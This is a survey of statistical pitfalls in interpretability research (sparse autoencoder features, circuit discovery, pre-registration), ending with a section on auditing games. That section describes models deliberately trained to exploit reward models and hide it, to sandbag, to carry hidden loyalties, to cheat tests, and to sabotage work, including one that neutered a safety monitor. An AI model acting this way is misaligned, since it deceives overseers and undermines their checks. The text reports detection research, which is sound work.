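*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) tests whether a model needs a feature, rather than whether the feature is associated with a label. Khera runs the model on the same input with and without the feature's contribution to the activations, a method called ablation, and compares the results. The null hypothesis is that the feature is not causally necessary for the task.

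Khera measures the evidence with e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the money held by a researcher who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis on each new result, at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. If it is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, so requiring an e-value of 20 is at least as strict as using a 5% threshold.

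This limit applies to the whole series of bets, so the researcher can check the result after every input and stop at any time. With ordinary p-values, repeated checks would cause the "look-elsewhen" problem described earlier. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same approach to calculate confidence intervals for experiments that intervene on a model. The intervals stay valid even if the researcher checks the results as they arrive or concentrates on inputs where the explanation seems likely to fail.

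To test many features at once, Khera uses a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure called e-BH, which controls the false discovery rate however the features are correlated. With *m* features and a target rate of *q*, the researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the last rank *k* at which the e-value is at least *m*/(*kq*), and reports the top *k* features. With 89 features and a 5% target, reporting a single feature requires an e-value of at least 1,780, while reporting six requires each to have an e-value of at least 297.

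Khera tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to work out who receives something. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". The procedure found six features that the model needed, while the knockoff method found none on the same data. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task.

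The two methods tested different null hypotheses, so this does not show that e-values are generally more powerful than knockoffs. The rule for choosing the knockoff threshold may also have made a short list impossible. The numerator in that rule is always at least 1, so at a 5% target the method must select at least 20 features or none. If Khera used the same rule and target, the knockoff method could not have selected just six features, however strong the evidence.

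### Associated features and necessary ones

An association between a feature and a behaviour does not show that the feature causes it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) illustrate this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* with an example they chose after their main analysis. Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on association, followed by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, selected 39 features for this task. Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely.

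Guo and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting the effect of removing a feature. One used the feature's association with the output, and the other used the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when the activation changes slightly. Among features whose removal had some effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases and the association in only 17–35%. The association measure used only the activation at the last token, so it predicted no effect for a feature that was active only earlier in the text.

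*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often an association leads to a specific causal effect. The researchers trained autoencoders on two Pythia models and labeled each feature with the next word it was most strongly associated with. They accepted a feature if that word was more than four times as common as usual when the feature was active. This test correctly rejected all 16 artificial features, which included random directions and scrambled copies.

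They then removed real features on new data. They counted a feature as supported if removing it worsened predictions of the associated word significantly more than predictions of other words. Of the strongly associated features they could evaluate, 45% passed this test, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about equally active. A strong association therefore made a specific effect more likely but did not guarantee one. The other 55% are not necessarily false findings, because the test can miss small effects.

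Researchers can also correct these causal tests for multiple comparisons. For example, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the effects of removing features that respond to a single word or piece of a word.

A feature can also be mislabeled even when its association is real. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, selected the 100 features that best distinguished step-by-step reasoning from ordinary text, as other researchers had done to find "reasoning features". They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. Many were apparently responding to words such as "wait" or "let",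 which are common in written reasoning.

Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and used the largest effect for each feature, which inflates these percentages somewhat. But they also had a language model write counterexamples for some of the remaining features, and none of the features they examined passed every test. No correction for multiple tests would have caught the problem, because the features really do distinguish the two kinds of text and would do so again on new data from the same sources.

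### Using the same data twice

Double dipping means choosing a feature because it did well on some data and then testing it on the same data. This exaggerates the result, because the feature probably did well partly by chance. Suppose a researcher compares 50 lies with 50 honest replies, and none of the 32,768 features is related to lying. If the features are independent, the best one will typically appear to separate the two groups by 0.8 standard deviations, even though its expected separation on new replies is zero.

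The exaggeration also affects real features. A feature with a true effect of 0.5 noise units passes the Bonferroni threshold in this search only if its measured effect is at least 0.93. As Bennett and colleagues point out for brain scans, correcting for multiple tests limits the number of false findings but does not correct the inflated size of the effects that pass.

In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated choosing the best of many candidates and calculating an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value. When no candidate had a real effect, the interval contained that value in only 0.85% of simulations. The figure rose to 78% with medium effects. With strong effects it reached 89%, because the chosen candidate was then nearly always the right one.

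A Bonferroni correction helps, but it can fall short when the search picks the wrong candidate. In another simulation, one candidate had a real effect and the others had none. Corrected 90% intervals contained the true value in 98% of all cases, but in only 81% of the cases where the wrong candidate ranked first.

Double dipping can be hard to recognise when it involves choosing groups rather than features. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes neuroscientists who measure neurons before and after a treatment and find no overall change. They then divide the neurons by initial activity and find that activity rose in the low group. But some of those neurons had low first readings only by chance, and their readings would have risen without any treatment. The same would happen if a researcher picked the replies with the lowest scores on a deception feature and measured them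 again after changing the prompt.

A search can still produce false findings when its selection rule is specified in advance. *The random analyst* (2026) explains that the data determine which analysis the rule selects, and the chance fluctuations that influence this selection also affect the reported result. Testing the selected analysis on independent data breaks that connection.

### The cost of a fresh sample

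The simplest way to guard against these false findings is sample splitting, in which the researcher uses one part of the data to choose a hypothesis and the other to test it. The statistician John Tukey called these two steps exploratory and confirmatory analysis, and he did not want researchers to give up exploratory analysis. In 1969 he asked, "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" (quoted by Neufeld and colleagues), meaning that researchers must find a hypothesis before they can test it.

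Suppose the researcher uses the first part of the data to narrow 32,768 features to the best 50, and the second part to test those 50 with a Bonferroni correction. A relevant feature has to score about 2.96 standard errors to be among the best 50, and then 3.09 on the new data. For an overall power of 80%, it needs about an 89% chance of passing each stage. The first stage takes about 17.7 units of data and the second 18.8, for a total of about 37, while a single corrected search of all the data needs 30. For an effect of half a noise unit, the two-stage search needs 293 replies of each kind and the single search needs 243.

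Splitting the data also reduces power when the amount of data is fixed. With the 78 lies and 112 honest replies in the running example, the chance of finding a feature with that effect falls from 10% to about 7%.

Splitting the data gives the test on the second part the correct false-alarm rate, even if nobody can count the tests run on the first part. But if a computer runs a fixed search over a known list of features, splitting wastes data that a single search, corrected for the number of tests, could use.

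In data carving, the researcher chooses a hypothesis using part of the data, then tests it on all of the data with a calculation that accounts for the choice. Neufeld and colleagues note that this is more powerful than splitting the data, but the calculation can be difficult and software for it is not generally available. The calculation also requires an exact description of how the researcher chose the hypothesis, which a researcher cannot give after a week of browsing through features.

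Splitting the data does not work for every question. Suppose a researcher clusters replies by their activations and wants to test on new replies whether the clusters really differ. The researcher must first assign the new replies to clusters, and doing so by their activations uses the new data twice as well, once to assign the clusters and once to test whether they differ.

Even when splitting is suitable, the two parts have to be independent. If a dataset contains many versions of the same prompt with only the names changed, a random split will put near-copies in both parts, and a feature that did well by luck in the first part may do well again in the second. The researcher should keep all versions of a prompt in the same part. The second part also stops being fresh if a feature fails there and the researcher tries another, so the researcher has to count each attempt as a separate test.

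## What a passed test of a circuit shows

A circuit that passes a test on fresh data is probably not a chance finding, but a very different circuit in the same model may pass the same test. Researchers have found two circuits in a small language model that perform the same task perfectly but share only 4% of their connections. A pass is therefore good evidence that the circuit's components can do the task, but much weaker evidence that the model does it only in that way.

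### Running part of a network

A circuit is sufficient for a task if the output still matches the full model's when researchers disable everything outside the circuit. It is necessary if the model cannot do the task without it. Gao and colleagues tested both properties for their circuits in small models.

When a connection is disabled, the component that reads from it still needs an input. Zero ablation supplies zeros, mean ablation supplies the connection's average value, and patching supplies the value the connection carries on a similar prompt without the crucial information. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", where the missing digits should be above 73. The substitute prompt has 1901 instead of 1973, so the patched connections no longer carry the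 number 73 but still carry most other information about the sentence. Patching therefore removes less information than zero ablation, and a circuit can pass a test that uses one and fail a test that uses the other.

### Tests whose null hypothesis is a perfect circuit

Shi and colleagues devised three strict tests and applied them to six circuits. Two were synthetic, made by compiling a short program into a small model. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, the docstring circuit predicts variable names in Python documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes dates like the one above. The indirect-object circuit performs the GPT-2 small task described earlier, predicting that John gave the drink to Mary.

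| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on a random input | Both synthetic circuits |
| Independence | With the circuit disabled, the model's performance is unrelated to that of the full model | Both synthetic circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Every connection in the circuit matters more than 90% of connections added at random | Both synthetic circuits, induction, docstring |

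The greater-than and indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

Unlike in most of the earlier tests, the null hypothesis here is that the circuit is ideal, and a circuit passes if the researcher fails to reject that hypothesis. A flawed circuit is therefore more likely to pass when the sample is small. Suppose a circuit does worse than the full model on 70% of inputs, and the equivalence test tolerates anything between 40% and 60%. With 20 inputs and a 5% false-alarm rate, the circuit would pass about 89% of the time. Reducing that to 20% would take about 140 inputs. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests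 miss a flawed circuit.

The equivalence test also measures only how often the circuit beats the model, not by how much. A circuit that did far better than the model on half the inputs and far worse on the other half would pass.

A circuit can fail every strict test and still be much better than a random one. Two looser tests use a more familiar null hypothesis, that the circuit is no better than most random circuits. All four circuits from trained models did well on these tests. The two from GPT-2 small matched the full model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Disabling any of the four did more damage than disabling a random circuit of equal size from the rest of the model.

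### Different circuits that pass the same tests

A circuit can outperform random circuits without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models. For most tasks, disabling the task's circuit did more damage than disabling a random set of similar components. But disabling another task's circuit did almost as much damage. With one discovery method, the difference between the two averaged 0.7 percentage points.

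Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56% when the same method found them, while circuits for the same task overlapped by 23% when different methods did. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but most of the neurons changed from one example to the next.

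A single circuit can also combine two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B two tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. A circuit extracted from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, and nearly all its connections came from the circuits for the two separate tasks. A researcher who thought the mixture was a single task could not have told from the score that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

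The same thing may happen within what researchers regard as one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as the same question in the active and the passive voice. The circuit for each variant also worked on the other in only 43 pairs.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the pair of circuits with 4% overlap. The researchers searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that performs the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, compared with about 46 expected by chance. Each circuit chose the right name every time, even with everything else set to zero. Disabling either one reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. By the usual standards, each circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary.

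The penalty was not essential. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting point, the circuits together used 6,560 different connections, only 20 of which appeared in every circuit. The circuits' average accuracy was above 99.9%.

Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three connections that chose the right name 87% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. A researcher who tested connections one at a time would have dismissed all three.

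*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) ruled out unreliable search methods as the explanation for these results in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained many circuits that made no errors, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations as a sequence of logical steps.

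### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. The model reads a random series of words, then the start of the same series again, and has to produce the word that came next the first time. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and from a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), giving 75 circuits in total.

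In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by only 37% on average. This is weak evidence that the circuits specialise, because circuits from the same band overlapped by only 39% when the researchers repeated the extraction with new words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested the effects of these differences. Connections the search had selected for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The researchers also inserted activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. At the best layer, the four larger models gave the answer to the prompt that the activations came from at least 94% of the time.

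Finding no difference is convincing only if the tests could have found one. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules, where the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, they confirmed separately that the rules relied on different components. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the tests can detect a large difference in mechanism. On the copying task, the tests could have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

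The same work revealed a flaw in a common way of measuring sufficiency. A circuit consists of particular connections, but many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. A circuit can therefore pass a sufficiency test because of connections that are not part of it. With only the connections common to all five conditions, the largest Pythia model had an accuracy of about 12%. Keeping every outgoing connection of the components involved raised this by 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points.

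### One task analysed in 15,840 ways

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analysis while keeping the model, GPT-2 small, and the indirect-object task fixed. Mahale combined different options for seven choices, including the discovery method, the kind of ablation, the measure of success and the rule for setting the circuit's size. Every option came from published work, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main analysis.

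Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about which layers are mainly responsible for the behaviour and how widely it is spread across components. A company might include such a claim in the technical documents required by the EU's AI Act. Two combinations picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, from 41% of combinations, was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it came from a few components, mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

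Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and a circuit with 10 can overlap by at most 0.1% with one that has 10,000. Given the number of circuits of each size, about 47% of pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, however similar the analyses were. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the claims differed in 27% of pairs.

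The figure was 42% for random sets of connections of the same sizes. The circuits therefore contain some information about the model. This comparison measures how stable the claims are, not how well the circuits perform. The advantage came entirely from circuits with up to 200 connections. With 500 to 2,000 connections, the random sets gave more consistent claims than the circuits did, because a large random set includes nearly every component and so almost always leads to the same description.

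No single choice explains the disagreement. Holding the measure of success constant had the largest effect, but claims still differed in 59% of pairs. These figures come from only one small model and one task. Mahale had registered a repeat on a Pythia model but had not yet run it.

### Are the different circuits equivalent?

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their circuits are functionally interchangeable, but Mahale concludes that the circuits from GPT-2 small are not, because they succeed on different inputs. Pairs of those circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of inputs, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

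A low kappa does not show that two circuits use different mechanisms. If two circuits are each right on 95% of inputs and their errors are independent, they agree on 90.5% of inputs and have a kappa of zero. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a kappa near zero even for circuits from the same frequency band, which are the least likely to use different mechanisms. A circuit's errors may depend on which connections the search happened to drop.

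The circuits themselves also differed between the studies:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Frequency of the words | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Circuit size | Similar within each model | 10 to 10,000 connections |
| Circuit accuracy | About 80% to 97% in the four larger models | About 51% for the smallest circuits, 95% for the largest |
| Test of equivalence | Using circuits and activations from one condition in another | Agreement on individual inputs |

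A circuit that is right 51% of the time is no better than guessing between the two names in the sentence. It isn't equivalent to a circuit that is right 95% of the time, and it would fail any reasonable test of sufficiency. Many of the circuits in Mahale's comparison are therefore poor explanations rather than good alternatives.

The two results are compatible. One procedure can produce accurate circuits that have different connections but no difference in function that the tests could detect. Changing the procedure can produce circuits that differ in accuracy as well as connections. Neither study shows that two accurate circuits for the same task use different mechanisms. Running the transfer tests on only the accurate circuits from GPT-2 small would test this more directly.

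One circuit extraction is not enough to support a claim about where a behaviour is located. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three extractions from the same band. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions and keeping only the connections that appear in most of them.

### When the evidence fits several explanations

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out from its rivals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the most common questions about circuits do not have identifiable answers, and that better estimates of uncertainty can't fix this on their own. Passing a test makes it more likely that a circuit can do the task. But if two circuits can both do it, they are equally likely to pass, so a pass isn't evidence for one over the other.

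The paper also argues that the chance of finding a spurious explanation that fits the data grows with the number and complexity of the explanations considered. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in Mahale's analysis, so there are about 4 × 10³⁸ possible circuits of ten connections. Correcting for that many tests would raise the data needed from 6.2 units for one test to only about 200. However, the correction only rules out circuits that fit by chance, not the many circuits that really can do the task.

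A researcher can get a clear winner by considering only a few candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that readers should treat such a short list as an assumption rather than a finding. If a researcher compares four possible circuits and one does best, the experiment supports that circuit over the other three but provides no evidence that the right circuit was among the four. A short list reduces the data needed, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how good the reasons were for excluding every other circuit.

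A realist can reply that the network runs one particular algorithm, whether or not current tests can identify it. On this view, if several explanations pass the tests, the tests are too weak. Researchers can read and change every number in a network, so they have a better chance than neuroscientists of designing stronger tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not reject this view, but points out that a realist still needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

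More varied interventions can help. For example, swapping activations between prompts can separate explanations that ablation cannot. But Méloux and colleagues found several different algorithms that passed every such swap in their small networks. Preferring the simplest explanation may not single one out either, since many incompatible circuits remained after selection for both accuracy and small size. The network may also have several pathways that can each do the task alone. In that case, the realist's true mechanism includes all of them, and any one circuit is an incomplete description.

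Whether it matters that several circuits can pass the same test depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could require an explanation only to predict or control the model's behaviour, not to be unique. Any of the passing circuits might then be good enough for inputs like those in the test, but circuits that fitted the test equally well can give different predictions on other kinds of input.

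### What pre-registration fixes

Pre-registration stops a researcher from trying many analyses and reporting the one that looks best. Mahale fixed the thresholds in advance and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. But registering an analysis does not make it the right one. Two researchers could register different settings from the 15,840 and follow their plans exactly. One could then attribute a behaviour to early layers while the other attributed it to late layers, even though each test had a valid false-alarm rate.

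Readers can detect this problem only if they see results from many reasonable settings. Mahale proposes accepting a claim only if a large enough share of the settings produce it. The most lenient version of this rule requires 80% of settings, but only 41% produced the most common claim.

A registered analysis can also mislead. Mahale planned to test whether the claims differed more often than the circuits' actual performance on individual inputs did, and to count a gap of more than 10 percentage points as support. Across all circuits, the gap was 33 points. This result was mostly due to mixing circuits of different sizes, which became clear only when Mahale also analyzed each size separately. The gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those six, performance differed more often than the claims did.

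## What auditing games show about the value of a hint

In the experiments with probes, features and circuits, the researchers already knew which behaviour they were studying. In an auditing game, a red team plants a flaw in a model, and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. The red team can then check whether the blue team found the flaw and how long that took. The blue team has to think of the right hypothesis as well as support it, so the game measures discovery and confirmation together.

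A hint is anything the blue team learns in advance about the flaw, such as what kind of behaviour it involves or what kind of input triggers it. Hints often help a lot, but they do not guarantee success. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the auditors knew which flaw to look for and still misjudged four of five models on their first attempt.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

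Most later games follow the design that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective involving reward models, programs that score a chatbot's replies during training in place of human raters. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just 47 separate habits. The training also taught it to hide this aim when questioned.

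Four teams investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to the supposed errors and list more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Hours worked, all members | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data, sparse autoencoders allowed | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data, sparse autoencoders allowed | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
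| 4 | Prompts and replies only | More than 70 | No |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up 1 in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in the main training dataset. Someone reading those texts at random would need to read about 6,900 to have a 50% chance of seeing one.

The table shows how many hours each team took to discover that the model had learned about these errors. Marks and colleagues stopped counting there because auditors who know to look for the errors can easily list them by searching the training data or asking the model. When asked directly about the fictional Oxford study that first catalogued the errors, the model describes the study and can list all 52. Nearly all the measured work therefore went into finding the hypothesis.

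Even the successful teams had a small hint, because their instructions mentioned "potentially concerning" behaviours. The researcher who became Team 1 put this phrase into a sentence about an AI model, ran it through the audited model, and inspected the most active features. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about errors in reward models. Marks and colleagues later used a small separate model to search the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. The vague phrase had reduced the reading from thousands of texts to 20, without any access to the audited model's internals.

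Team 1's time of 1.5 hours makes the search look easier than it was. The organisers had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders, but they split it in two because one member found the documents before most of the others had woken up. Team 1's time is therefore the fastest from a larger group, selected after the result was known, much like choosing the best of many features after testing them all. The rest of the group became Team 2 and needed 31 hours.

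The teams also spent time on false leads. Two investigated why the model treated 2025 as the current year, which was a side effect of the invented documents. Some looked for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that the model tended to add to its replies. A researcher testing a stated hypothesis about reward models would have had no reason to pursue either lead.

Team 4 never found the objective and identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviours. It came close at times. When asked to rate its own tendency to flatter and please from 1 to 10, the model gave an average answer of 8.5. But without the training data, the team could not rule out that someone had directly trained the model to show each odd behaviour. In the second part of the game, the organisers pointed out one such behaviour, a habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and asked what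 caused it. The other teams had already solved the game without this hint, and it did not lead Team 4 to the cause.

The gap between 1.5 hours and more than 70 hours does not measure the value of a hint. Team 4 lacked the weights and the training data, and its members came from outside Anthropic, so several things could explain its failure. The teams also differed in size and background, and they all studied the same model.

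A later experiment shows how knowing the answer can help a researcher recognize evidence. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. After they trained it to resist questioning, two prompting techniques that had exposed the original model's secret in about 1% and 11% of attempts almost never worked. They did find a sparse autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited the supposed errors, whether quoting a country's population or recommending a film. But they knew what they were looking for and did not run a blind game. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor without the hypothesis might have overlooked it.

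### Changing the hint

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) varied the hints within their games. The blue team received two similar models and had to identify the flawed one, so a random guess would be right half the time.

The first round used networks that classify images. The flawed ones labelled any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The most successful method made small changes to images, chosen to cause as much error as possible, and compared how the two networks coped. Another method added random noise instead. The blue team tried both methods with different hints:

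| Method | Hint | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Changes chosen to cause errors | None | 82% |
| Changes chosen to cause errors | Colour statistics of the training images | 82% |
| Changes chosen to cause errors | Too many trucks in the flawed network's training data | 100% |
| Random noise | None | 58% |
| Random noise | Too many trucks in the flawed network's training data | 54% |

The hint about trucks let the blue team look at one class of image instead of ten. If only trucks carry the signal, averaging over all ten classes adds noise from the other nine. If the noise is also equal and independent in each class, looking only at trucks makes the signal √10, or about 3.2, times larger relative to the noise. That would raise 82% accuracy to 99.8%, which is close to what the blue team found. A hint about where to look helps only if the method can detect the signal there. The same hint did nothing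 for the random-noise method, which was hardly better than guessing to begin with.

The blue team answered every question correctly, confirming which network was flawed, but they could not reconstruct the red triangle and so did not discover the flaw.

In the second round, the blue team used the same method without a hint and identified the flawed networks every time. The red team had trained the good networks, but not the flawed ones, to withstand this kind of altered image. The method happened to measure the one property in which the networks differed, as a matched filter would.

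The language models were harder to audit. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, another version of the work on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, concludes in its abstract that effective audits of language models required some hint. One model had learned to recommend a brand of detergent, and the blue team noticed this only after a hint led them to ask about laundry. Another had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter, which the blue team discovered by comparing how well the two models predicted book titles, but only after a very strong hint. Standard benchmarks had shown little or nothing in either case, probably because they hardly touch on laundry or Harry Potter. As with a hidden trigger, the effect size is zero on inputs that do not involve the flaw, and the hints led the team to inputs that did.

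There were exceptions in both directions. When the red team hid a user's personal details in a model's instructions, the blue team extracted the full instructions without a hint. When a model had learned to claim that incurable diseases could be cured, the blue team received a hint about cancer and noticed that the model's stories about patients ended unusually happily, but never worked out the flaw. Balappanawar and colleagues describe their work as exploratory. With four rounds on language models, each with a different flaw and different hints, they could not measure how much a hint helps on average.

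### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human auditors cannot replay a game once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and opposition to AI regulation. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model to conceal it, which gave 56 models.

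The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied inputs for the target model and returned all the results to the agent.

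Tools that read or change activations did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, these tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with them. One tool, which added an "honesty" direction to the activations, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

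In one case, a sparse autoencoder seems to have supplied the missing hint. The default agent identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, while the agent with sparse autoencoder features identified it in 8 of 16. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, and they led the agent to ask about AI policy until the model revealed its bias. With several other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs on this model.

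Sheshadri and colleagues present this as a case study, and it isn't typical. Across all the models, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. If the features made no difference, a gap as large as 1 against 8 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time in any one comparison. But the experiment made 672 comparisons, testing 12 tools against the default on 56 models, so chance alone could produce about five such gaps.

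In another case, the agent saw good evidence but still missed the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. It did not give the model an impossible problem and check for a faked solution, which would have been a simple test for anyone with the right hypothesis.

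Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to pick the right hypothesis from a large space. They rely on this difference to develop their tools. To measure how informative a tool is, they tell another AI model what the planted behaviour is and ask it whether the tool's output points to that behaviour. A tool can do well on this measure and still not help an agent that hasn't been told what the behaviour is.

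Good tools also failed to help for reasons other than the difficulty of finding a hypothesis. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had a simple text-completion tool, it never used the tool. Some tools, including one that supplied summaries of preset test scenarios, distracted the agent from flaws it would otherwise have found.

### Ten guesses and no innocent models

The *AuditBench* score does not penalise wrong guesses. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the agent never has to recognise a harmless model. Even with the best tool, about 94% of guesses are wrong, assuming one guess in each successful run is right.

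The scoring also shows how much a list of candidates helps. Someone who knew the 14 behaviours could name ten at random, without examining the model, and succeed 71% of the time, which is better than the agent did with any tool. The agent did not have the list, and much of its task was to think of behaviours that belonged on it.

Ten guesses are still useful if someone tests them afterwards, because testing ten hypotheses takes only about twice as much data as testing one. An auditor who narrows an unlimited range of possible flaws to ten has therefore removed most of the statistical difficulty, provided the ten include the right one. With the best tool, they did in 58% of runs.

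The follow-up test needs a harmless model for comparison, because it can also appear to confess. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, asked a model with no planted behaviour about its hidden goals and compared its answers with each of the 14 behaviours. For 12 of them, at most 1.5% of the answers matched. For the other two, which were seeking users' emotional attachment and promoting itself, 16.5% matched. When pressed to name a goal, the model often invented one about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer. These percentages are the highest from 35 saved versions of the model, so they are somewhat inflated.

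Models that really had these two behaviours, after similar training, confessed in 97% to 100% of answers. Comparing confession rates would therefore easily distinguish them from the harmless model, but an auditor who treated any confession as proof would not be able to tell them apart. Prasanna and colleagues also ran an audit in which the investigating AI could answer that there was no hidden behaviour, an option the *AuditBench* agent lacks.

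### Auditors who knew what to look for

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked a human auditor the very specific question of which of five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were saboteurs. They had trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two were harmless. An automated agent first tested the models with the same settings as Anthropic's real pre-release audits, which produce about 2,100 test conversations. The auditor then had two hours to answer, and classified all five correctly.

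Random guessing would get all five right 1 time in 32, so the score alone is modest evidence. The auditor's examples are more convincing. One model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and its fix was to make the monitor look for nothing.

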